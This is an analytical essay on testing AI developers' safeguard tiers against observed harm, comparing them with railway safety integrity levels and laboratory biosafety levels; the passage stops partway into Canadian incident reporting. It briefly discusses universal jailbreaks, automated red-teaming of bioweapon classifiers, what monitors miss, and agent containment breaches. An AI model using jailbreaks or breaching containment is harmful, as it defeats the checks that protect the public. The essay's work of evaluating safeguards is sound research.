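# Testing AI safeguard tiers against observed harm

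## What safeguard tiers are, and what it means to calibrate them

A safeguard tier is a named set of protections that an AI developer must apply to a model, with stricter protections at each higher tier. Companies that build the most capable systems, usually called frontier developers, place a model in a higher tier if someone could do more damage with it, or if it could do more damage acting on its own. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its scheme, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such policies and lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

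Tiers make sense because safeguards have drawbacks. Filters that screen a model's answers use computing power and sometimes block a chemist's legitimate question. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that gave every model the top tier would accept these drawbacks even where there was little to guard against. Whether the upper tiers reduce harm is an empirical question, and the natural evidence to examine is the record of incidents, near-misses and safeguard failures.

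### How a tier takes effect

A model needs a stricter tier when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. Before release, the developer evaluates the model by giving it tasks that stand in for steps towards, say, a biological weapon, and by having specialists probe it by hand. If the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer's own policy forbids release until the stricter protections are in place. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had nearly this rule. Anthropic could release a model under its existing standard if the model's abilities were far enough below every threshold. Before releasing a model that had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the next set of safeguards in place and confirm through a further assessment that the model did not need even stronger ones.

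Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections. Separate models called classifiers scan questions and answers and block a narrow class of them, and slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed. Outsiders earn rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Tighter security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. Together these must make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question." Anthropic rewrote its policy on these safeguards in February 2026. One threshold in the current version is the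 point at which AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two upper levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced Astra, the first model at Critical. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these rules may soon change.

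Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as levels at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm." According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to a level drawn up by the research organisation RAND. For the protections around a deployed model, Google sets a procedure but doesn't specify the mitigations in advance. They "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" (T/CCL includes both the critical levels and a lower, "tracked" kind).

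So current practice only partly fits the simple picture in which an evaluation finds that a model has crossed a threshold and a fixed set of protections becomes mandatory. "Mandatory" here means that the developer binds itself; Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, called it a "voluntary framework". Protections can also be triggered without a finding that the model crossed a threshold. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed it, and it kept open the option of returning to the lower standard. The commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Google's assessment of its newest model likewise "cannot rule out various thresholds." In November 2026, Anthropic went further and determined that it had met its AI research threshold based on what it expected from future models, according to a company filing quoted in Zinner (2026),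 *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet that threshold.

It is sensible for a developer to apply a strict tier to a model that may lack the dangerous ability, but doing so complicates any later test. If no harm follows, the protections may have prevented it, or the model may never have been capable of it.

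### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Google uses "calibrate" to mean matching protections to danger in advance, and says its process aims "to calibrate mitigations to T/CCLs". A developer can do this with threat models and expert judgement, before observing any incidents. Outcome calibration instead means checking what a tier is supposed to achieve against the harm observed under it, much as one checks a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. This is possible only if the tier has a stated aim, just as the forecaster can be checked only if they give percentages.

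*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, following the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. Counting harmful events is not enough to judge a safeguard tier, because a tier that prevents a hundred trivial misuses but lets through one catastrophe has done badly.

### Three claims about a tier

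People who say that a tier works can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one meaning may be worthless for another.

The comparative claim is that a tier lowers harm compared with the tier below it. Testing it requires harm rates under both tiers, for the same model or models of similar ability, with similar users over a similar period. Ordinary records rarely allow this comparison because developers apply the stricter tier to the more dangerous models. This can make the stricter tier look useless or even harmful, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Random assignment would solve the problem, as would a well-timed change of tier on a single model. Because the comparative claim sets no target for harm, a tier could meet it by halving the harm and still leave far too much.

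The rate claim is that harm under a tier stays below a stated figure, for example one serious event in a million sessions. Railway engineers use similar figures when they assign safety integrity levels, four grades of rigour each tied to a band of tolerable dangerous failure rates. Testing the claim requires a number, a definition of the event that everyone agrees on before counting starts, a reliable count, and a measure of how much use the count covers. The test does not need a comparison with a lower tier. Even if the claim is true, the reason may be unrelated to the tier, for example that nobody made a serious attempt to cause harm that year.

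The sufficiency claim is that a tier is enough for the capability that triggers it. All three developers make claims of this kind. Anthropic wrote that its measures made it robust to persistent attempts at misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access." Google's test is whether its mitigations have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". To support such a claim, a developer would have to show that the model has the dangerous ability, that capable people tried hard to use it and failed (or would fail if they tried), and that the remaining risk is below some limit.

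The weak point is the limit on acceptable risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the necessary and sufficient condition at any dangerous capability level, so the phrase adds nothing. The objection seems right about the wording. In the standard sequence that Ziosi and colleagues set out, an organisation fixes its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. If a developer did so and named a tolerable frequency for harm of a given severity, its claim of sufficiency would become a claim that harm stays within that frequency when the model has the dangerous capability and people try to exploit it. Without such a figure, a bad enough disaster could still refute the claim of sufficiency, but a moderately bad record could not.

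Google names some of the considerations it uses to decide what is "acceptable". One is "the historical incidence and severity of related events", so outcome data has at least a formal place in the decision. Another is what rival models already offer. Google reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk. That is a fair point about marginal risk, but it means a model could pass with protections that prevent no harm, because the harm would happen anyway through someone else's product. A tier can therefore be acceptable in this sense even if the comparative claim about it is false.

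### Exposure, and why a count is not a rate

Exposure is the amount of use that a count of events covers, measured in units such as operating hours, attempts, or agent runs (an agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools). It is the denominator of a rate. Suppose a developer records three incidents under its lower tier and nine under its higher tier. If the lower tier covered one million conversations and the higher tier thirty million, the rates are 3 and 0.3 per million, so the higher tier has three times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate. With other exposures, the same counts could give equal rates or any other ratio, so the counts alone don't determine the rates.

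The unit of observation matters as much as the sample size. Most people who talk to a chatbot have no wish to build a weapon, so their conversations don't test a safeguard against weapon-building. Ten million conversations without harm may contain only forty serious attempts, and any estimate of how often serious attempts succeed depends on those forty. A developer can count its conversations exactly but has little idea how many are serious attempts, because competent attackers try to hide their intent.

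The numerator is also hard to measure, because stricter tiers usually bring more monitoring, and more monitoring finds more incidents. A tier can therefore raise the recorded rate while lowering the true one. Anthropic's slower monitoring under ASL-3 lets the company estimate how often users get past the real-time classifiers. This estimate is the right kind of figure because it is a frequency over known traffic, but it covers only what the monitors can detect in the data available under retention and privacy limits.

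### What an empty record can show

The observed count for the worst harms is often zero, which does not show that the risk is zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large the risk could still be. If *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an event per trial is close to 3/*n*.

If each trial has probability *p* of an event, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

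If 1,000 agent runs produce no containment breach, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3% per run (the exact figure is 0.299%). The true rate may be far lower, but the record is compatible with about one breach every 334 runs. At that rate, a company that starts a million runs a week could expect about 3,000 breaches a week. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a breach. A single breach would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, and the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

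By the same arithmetic, ten million harmless conversations imply a risk of at most 3 in ten million per conversation, but forty failed serious attempts imply only that each attempt has at most about a 7% chance of success.

This bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. A thousand runs made up of ten test scenarios, each repeated a hundred times, may hold little more information than ten trials, and ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. Attackers violate the assumption more severely. Once one of them finds a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful requests, everyone who learns of it can succeed, and the clean record from before the discovery no longer limits how high the failure rate could be.

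### Evidence that stops short of harm

Since harm is rare, people also look for more frequent events, such as near-misses, in which a protection fails but the harm it guards against does not follow. For example, a user might coax a forbidden answer out of a model but never act on it. OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others help prevent harm, and we would expect to see near-misses before harm in a system designed this way. Near-miss counts need a denominator, just as harm counts do. Estimating harm from near-misses also requires knowing what fraction of such failures lead to harm, and nobody has observed that fraction for catastrophes.

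A surrogate measure is a quantity that people measure in place of harm, such as the hours testers need to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. The company built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks. Its goal was an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined, and in October it declared the goal met. Tests like these produce results within months and without loss of life. But a stronger tester finds more holes in an unchanged safeguard, so the measure depends on the tester's skill as well as the safeguard's quality. Its link to real harm is also an assumption until somebody checks it.

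Engineers also distinguish process evidence, which concerns how people built a system, from product evidence, which concerns how the finished system behaves. Anthropic's ASL-3 report contains both. A table in the report lists measures for each requirement of the standard. For threat modelling, it lists consultation with experts, which is process evidence because it shows that Anthropic did the work. Anthropic also reports that the bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which is product evidence. Observed harm under a tier is product evidence too, gathered in real use instead of in a test.

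Developers tend to rely on process evidence when the tolerable failure rate is very low. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in ten million takes about thirty million trials without a failure, and no developer can run that many realistic trials of a safeguard against a biological attack. A developer can instead show that it followed a demanding procedure, but this assumes that more demanding procedures yield safer systems. Testing that assumption would require comparing the failures of systems built to stricter and looser grades.

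## Safety integrity levels and the record of railway signalling

Railway signalling is a promising place to look for such a comparison because engineers have assigned safety integrity levels (SILs) to its electronic systems for decades, and thousands of those systems are in service. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety equipment. Railways apply them through three European standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. Each SIL applies to a safety function, a job that equipment must do to prevent harm, such as keeping a signal at red while a train occupies the track ahead.

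### Four bands and what they leave out

For functions that operate continuously, *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) gives the band for each level. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the number of failure-free hours that would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that a system meets the looser end of its band. The last column converts these hours into years for one unit running continuously.

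| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 34,000 |

Suppliers have to show that a system meets these figures only for what the standards call random failures, which occur as hardware wears out, at rates engineers can estimate from test data and experience. Systematic failures come from faults in design or specification. All software failures are systematic, because software does not wear out. A bug is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Nobody can reliably predict how often that will happen, so EN 50126 leaves systematic failures out of the calculation. Roger Short, a retired engineer, quotes the rule in *Does SIL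 Live up to Expectations?* (2019) that "only random failures are considered" when a supplier demonstrates that it meets the target. To control systematic failures, the supplier follows the development methods that the standards prescribe for the level.

A supplier can show that a SIL 4 system meets a target of 10^-9 per hour with a calculation that ignores every bug in its software. If the bugs cause a dangerous failure once in a million hours, the real system is a thousand times worse than the calculated one. Short thinks it reasonable for railways to expect the finished system, bugs included, to meet the number in the standard. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) go further in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, arguing that if software carries out part of a safety function that must achieve a certain reliability, the software has a reliability requirement too, whether or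 not the standard states one. They believe suppliers should routinely demonstrate that their software meets this requirement, but know of very few cases in which one has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the history of this gap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive first introduced levels of safety integrity as a substitute for numbers, because engineers thought they could not treat systematic failures probabilistically. IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the same levels, so "SIL 4" now refers both to a target failure rate for the whole function and to a set of methods for writing the software.

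### How techniques came to belong to levels

By the early 1980s software engineers had many techniques for preventing or finding errors. According to Short, the experts who drafted what became IEC 61508 sorted these techniques into four groups by how well they expected them to perform. They must have relied on engineering judgement, he writes, because they had little or no data on how well any of them worked. He compares the approach to welding, where nobody can test every weld, so everyone relies on the procedure and the welder's skill. The comparison is helpful but too generous to the software methods, because engineers can cut up sample welds to test a procedure, and the drafting experts had no comparable evidence.

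Bishop finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. One of his reasons is program size. He says good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per thousand lines of code, so the same methods might leave three faults in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line one. A fixed list of techniques can hardly guarantee the same failure rate for both. Short points out that the railway standard EN 50128 prescribes the same software measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, so the four bands of failure rate share only two sets of software methods.

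Bishop also tried a small field check on an anonymous system of about 200,000 lines, built by a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. He then used a worst-case formula. If *N* faults remain after *T* hours of realistic testing, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate is at most *N*/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. Frequently triggered faults will probably show up in testing, and very rarely triggered ones add little to the failure rate. The worst fault has a rate between these extremes, 1/*T*, and a 1/*e* chance of surviving the test.

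With 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gives a worst-case rate of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one every 100,000 hours. Bishop reports empirical arguments that the true rate is at best about ten times lower than the bound, which would still be outside the SIL 1 band. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but this is weak evidence about its failure rate, because a system that failed every 3,000 hours on average would have a 37% chance of doing the same. The system was still acceptable in its setting because other protections guarded against harm from its failures. A single system with an estimated fault count can't show what SIL 1 methods usually deliver, but Bishop says the data are fairly typical, judging by other SIL 1 developments.

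### Why testing cannot close the gap

A supplier cannot replace the argument about methods with statistical testing of the finished system, because such testing does not reach even the lowest safety integrity level. Habli and colleagues put the limit of statistical testing before release at about 10^-3 to 10^-4 failures per hour, and the SIL 1 band starts at 10^-5.

Demonstrating the top level, SIL 4, by testing would take impractically long. By the rule of three, a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour at 95% confidence needs 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 34,000 years on ten. At 99% confidence it needs 4.6 × 10^9 hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that gives the same two figures for SIL 4. Both are ten times Ladkin's figures because the annex uses the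 stricter end of the SIL 4 band.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a harder case, a system whose permitted probability of failure is 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10^10 hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies on test.

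Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours of operation without a failure. The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is

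*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have watched a billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest mainly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who needs a median of a million hours to failure and will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour median before the test begins.

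Fixing bugs during testing has diminishing returns, because frequent bugs surface first and the remaining ones take ever longer to appear. Engineers use reliability growth models to extrapolate from the failures they have already found and repaired. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to an experimental program and found that meeting their target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to find.

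A supplier could also cite the past success of its methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced *n* good systems in *n* attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next one being good. After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system misses its target. The calculation assumes, generously, that someone could tell that the first ten had met theirs.

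Cheaper computing has since relaxed the limit on testing time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that developers can now simulate very long tests. Confidence is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers does so correctly. Their objection was to claims about a particular system before it has been in use. Once a large fleet has built up billions of hours in service, its failures can be counted.

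### Short's estimate from equipment in service

Short set out to find the actual rate of unsafe failures in SIL 4 signalling from all causes, including software. He had poor data on both the number of failures and the exposure, which he measured in equipment hours (units multiplied by their time in service).

He first estimated exposure. Four of his five sources are types of interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. The fifth is the on-board computer of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). For interlockings, he took the number in service from suppliers or their data sheets, assumed it had grown steadily since the first installation, and counted no new units after the date of that figure.

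| Equipment | Units in service | Equipment hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles (2018) | 3.0 × 10^8 |
| SSI interlocking | about 750 (2007) | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Westrace interlocking | over 1,200 (2014) | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| LockTrac L90 interlocking | about 400 (2014) | 0.6 × 10^8 |
| Elektra interlocking | 310 (2016) | 0.5 × 10^8 |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10^8 |

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system, and he was confident there had been none because railway accidents attract so much attention. Since an empty record does not mean zero risk, he assumed one accident for the numerator. One accident in 7.1 × 10^8 hours is a rate of 1.4 × 10^-9 per hour.

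That is close to the strictest figure in the standards, but the SIL bands refer to unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident. Short therefore needed the number of unsafe failures per accident. Nobody publishes that figure for electronic signalling, so he used the ratio for signals passed at danger, in which a train runs past a red signal. In Britain from 1992 to 2001, these events caused four accidents, and just over 200 a year had the potential to cause one, or about 500 for each accident. He widened the ratio to between 100 and 1,000 and multiplied it by the accident rate, rounded to 10^-9, to get 10^-7 to 10^-6 unsafe failures per hour.

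This is the band for SIL 2. Short says himself that readers may feel a sense of anti-climax.

Short attributed much of the shortfall to missing data. He conjectured that the four interlocking types represent half of all interlocking hours, and that each interlocking has 25 remote terminals, which connect it to the signals and points, and 25 axle counter evaluators, which detect trains by counting wheels. These assumptions raise the total to about 4.2 × 10^10 hours. If there is still only one assumed accident, with 500 corresponding failures, the rate falls to 1.2 × 10^-8, which Short rounds to 10^-8, the edge of the SIL 4 band. Because about 97% of those hours belong to terminals and axle counters that he did not count, the result is no more than what he calls it, a conjecture that needs more data.

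### How well the assumptions hold

The common practice of treating zero accidents as one gives an upper bound with only about 63% confidence. At the usual 95%, the rule of three gives an accident rate of up to 4.2 × 10^-9 per hour. With 500 unsafe failures per accident, that implies up to 2.1 × 10^-6 unsafe failures per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Without rounding, Short's own range runs from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-6, and the top of it also falls in SIL 1. These are upper bounds, however, and the real rate could be far lower.

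The borrowed ratio is the weakest part of Short's estimate. It relies on only four accidents, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,800 events per accident. The analogy between passing a red signal and being shown a false green is also loose. Short argues that the same circumstances prevent most accidents in both cases, since there may be no other train nearby or the driver may see the danger and brake. But a driver who has passed a red signal may realise it and stop, whereas a driver with a false green has no reason to suspect anything. If false greens lead to accidents more often, there are fewer failures behind each accident and Short's estimate is too pessimistic. Judging by its title, his source for the four accidents is a study of fatal accidents. If it left out non-fatal ones, the ratio is too high for that reason as well.

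Short had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures. The count is uncertain because one happened during testing, before the equipment entered service. Two or three failures in 7.1 × 10^8 hours would be a rate of 3 to 4 × 10^-9 per hour, well within SIL 4. That rate is probably much too low, because one engineer can't have heard of every failure, and Short doesn't say whether the failures he knew of involved the equipment he counted. His published estimate is up to several hundred times higher, and the whole difference comes from not knowing how many unsafe failures there were.

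Many such failures probably go unrecorded. Short notes that if a signal wrongly shows green when nobody is there to see it, the fault is likely to go undetected. A count of accidents also misses serious failures that do no harm. A failure count should include events such as the loss of speed-restriction data on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, provided that the equipment at fault carried a SIL 4 claim. The European Union Agency for Railways publishes a count of unsafe signalling failures, which averaged just under 500 a year from 2011 to 2015. Short could not use it because the agency's report doesn't separate electronic systems from older equipment or give causes.

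The exposure figures are rougher than they look in the table, though they mostly err on the cautious side. Short counted only a third of the gross ERTMS hours, because trains spend much of the day idle and the figures were for vehicles under contract. For LockTrac L90 he had only a number of signals, and he guessed that each interlocking controls 50. Such errors might change the total by a factor of two or so, much less than the uncertainty in the ratio. It matters more that some of the interlockings, such as SSI from 1985, are older than the standards. Short defends including them by arguing that the standards codified what good engineers already did. If so, the record is evidence for the engineers' practice but doesn't show whether turning that practice into levels added anything.

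Critics also object to adding up hours across many copies of a program. Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies for an hour each provides little evidence about whether one copy will run for a second hour. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on the next leap day, along with every other copy. Short anticipated the objection and replied that a thousand copies are one program running in a thousand different situations. His reply works for bugs that depend on an unusual track layout or sequence of trains, because more sites mean more chances to trigger them, but not for bugs that depend on the date or on how long the software has been running.

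Ladkin lists conditions that operating records must meet to support a reliability claim. Past and future inputs must have the same distribution, and someone must have detected and recorded every failure. The condition on inputs matters most to a buyer who wants to use an existing product in a new place. It matters less for Short, who was estimating what had already happened across a fleet, but his data plainly fail the condition on detection.

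Judging the level itself depends on the number of designs as well as the number of hours. Short's interlocking hours come from four designs. Even if all four met their target, the chance that a fifth would too is only five in six by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The four may also be unrepresentative, because their suppliers chose to publish or provide the figures, and suppliers are less likely to feature a product with a bad record in a sales brochure.

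Better data could fix most of these weaknesses, but the study would still not compare safety integrity levels. Short looked only at SIL 4 because those systems are critical, widespread and easy to identify. A complete count might establish that SIL 4 equipment fails less than once in 10^8 hours, but it could not show that the same equipment would have failed more often if its makers had worked to SIL 2.

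### How far the levels remain uncalibrated

In a similar study of civil aviation, *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, Shooman (1996) analysed United States federal aviation databases. Short reports that Shooman found evidence of failure rates below 10^-7 per hour in software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Habli and colleagues give the requirement for such software as 10^-9 per flying hour, so the evidence is a hundred times too weak to confirm that the software meets it, though the rate is still much lower than testing before release can demonstrate. The figure is for the most critical software and allows no comparison with lower levels. DO-178B, aviation's software standard at the time, avoided the railway standards' difficulty by stating that its levels do not imply a failure rate.

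Some parts of these schemes have therefore been checked against experience. Component data support the random hardware part of the SIL calculation, and Short and Shooman each compared a target for critical systems with years of operation. Both came within a factor of about a hundred of confirming their targets. Neither found evidence that the critical systems were unsafe, and Short's accident record in particular is good.

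The claim does hold for the link between development methods and failure rates. Experts assigned the methods without failure data, and later evidence has not made up for that. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found "little hard evidence" that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, although they thought it reasonable in principle to ask for stricter practices in more critical systems. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 did not agree on what meeting a SIL allows anyone to claim about a system's reliability. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) judged that software certification schemes had "a mixed record", with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

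The most direct statement on whether higher levels do better than lower ones comes from John McDermid in 2001, quoted by Habli and colleagues. He wrote that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. He acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive, and it does not show that the levels make no difference.

Some of the data for a test may already exist. Short has no doubt that railway suppliers and infrastructure managers collect and analyse failure records, but he does not expect them to publish the results. A test would need those records sorted by level, with software failures separated from component wear and hours in service given for each group. For railway software, the useful comparison would be between SIL 2 and SIL 3, because the prescribed methods change between those levels. Lower levels would also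 be easier to study. Confirming that a system meets the looser end of the SIL 2 band takes three million failure-free hours, which 350 units would accumulate in about a year.

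## Biosafety levels and laboratory-acquired infections

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes also follow four graded safety levels, and Canadian law requires them to report their accidents. The Canadian government publishes the totals, so biosafety, unlike railway signalling, has a national count of failures with at least a rough measure of exposure.

A biosafety level, or BSL, is a set of requirements for the rooms, equipment and working practices that protect staff and the public from microbes. BSL-1 is roughly a teaching laboratory with open benches. At BSL-2, staff restrict access and use a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated and partly enclosed workspace, for procedures that may release infectious droplets. A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other work areas and has double-door entry, filtered exhaust air, and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows inwards.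 BSL-4 adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, for microbes such as the Ebola virus. Canada has four similar levels, called containment levels.

### How the levels came about

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) traces how biosafety levels grew out of surveys of infected laboratory workers. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. In 1965 Allen and colleagues graded pathogens from A to H and laboratories from 1 to 3. Wedum proposed four levels of risk for pathogens in 1969, and the US Public Health Service later confirmed them. By 1976 Pike had counted 3,921 infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983, with detailed requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4.

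Those early surveys could help in designing the levels but not in testing them, because the levels did not yet exist. Testing them would have required later surveys that sorted infections by level and counted the people working at each. *Laboratory Areas*, a guide from the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), cites American surveys from 1978 to 1986 that found 3 to 3.5 infections per 1,000 laboratory employees a year. Measuring infections per employee is sensible, but a single rate for all laboratories cannot be used to compare levels. The guide describes the present rate as unknown and cites an estimate of 1 to 5 per 1,000. That range includes the old figure, so it is unclear whether infections have become rarer since the 1980s.

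Wedum's grading of pathogens survives in today's four risk groups. Risk Group 1 microbes do not cause disease in healthy adults, and Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious. Group 3 and Group 4 microbes can both kill, but Group 4 microbes pose a high risk to the wider community, rather than a low one, and usually have no treatment. In a draft of its manual's fourth edition, WHO calls it a misconception that a Group 3 microbe always belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory, because the danger also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. A 2026 proposal, *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, likewise argues that the same organism may need different containment depending on how people handle it. Matching containment to the procedure is sensible, but it means that a record of which microbe infected someone doesn't show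 the level at which they were working.

### Scarce evidence on containment

Kimman, Smit and Klein (2008), in *Evidence-Based Biosafety*, reviewed the evidence for measures that protect people and the environment from microbes in laboratories. They found data on how well equipment and laboratories contain microbes "scarce and fragmented", which made infections among staff an important source of evidence. But most infections seemed to have no direct cause. They suggest that staff had not noticed a failure or that the containment may have been insufficient. A laboratory would respond to an unnoticed failure with better training or detection, and to insufficient containment with a stricter biosafety level, but it cannot tell which it needs from an infection without a known cause. *Evidence-Based Biosafety* concludes that nobody knows how much specific measures contribute to overall safety. It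 also reports far fewer accidents with genetically modified microbes than with others, but these are counts, and laboratories may do less work with modified microbes or use milder strains.

Fifteen years later many of the gaps remained. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, searched the literature on nine pathogens or groups of pathogens for a project run by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and Chatham House, a London policy institute. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should recertify safety cabinets, although once a year is the norm. Some laboratories require staff to shower on leaving even when there is no immediate risk of contamination, and it is unclear whether the shower removes microbes or just reminds people to change their clothes. The dose of H5N1 avian influenza that would infect a person is unknown. Blacksell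 and colleagues want research to replace what they call biosafety "folklore", and they want a global system for reporting laboratory infections and escapes. They also suggest reviewing whether risk groups are useful.

They warn that extra precautions can do harm. Unnecessary measures may distract or demotivate workers, and unsound ones may give them a false sense of security. If so, a stricter level in any graded scheme is not necessarily safer in every respect, and each step up needs its own evidence of improvement.

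None of this suggests that containment is useless. The American manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* describes a worker in a hospital-type laboratory who accidentally cultured *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that can spread through the air, on an open bench. Eight of the 26 laboratory members (31%) became infected. The case is good evidence that working with this bacterium on an open bench is dangerous. But people write up such lapses because someone fell ill, so it can't show how often a similar lapse is harmless, or how much protection the other parts of a biosafety level add.

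Inspectors can more easily check whether laboratories have the required measures. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* gives checklist scores for 32 European BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in 2016 and 2017. All but one scored at least 0.87 out of 1.00 on design and infrastructure. These scores are process evidence and don't show how many infections the measures prevented.

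### Canada's mandatory reports

Canada has the best available data on outcomes. Laboratories there need a licence to work with microbes in Risk Group 2 or above, and since the end of 2015 they have had to report incidents to a national system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada. An exposure incident is one in which somebody risked infection or poisoning through contact with infectious material or a toxin, or by being close to it.

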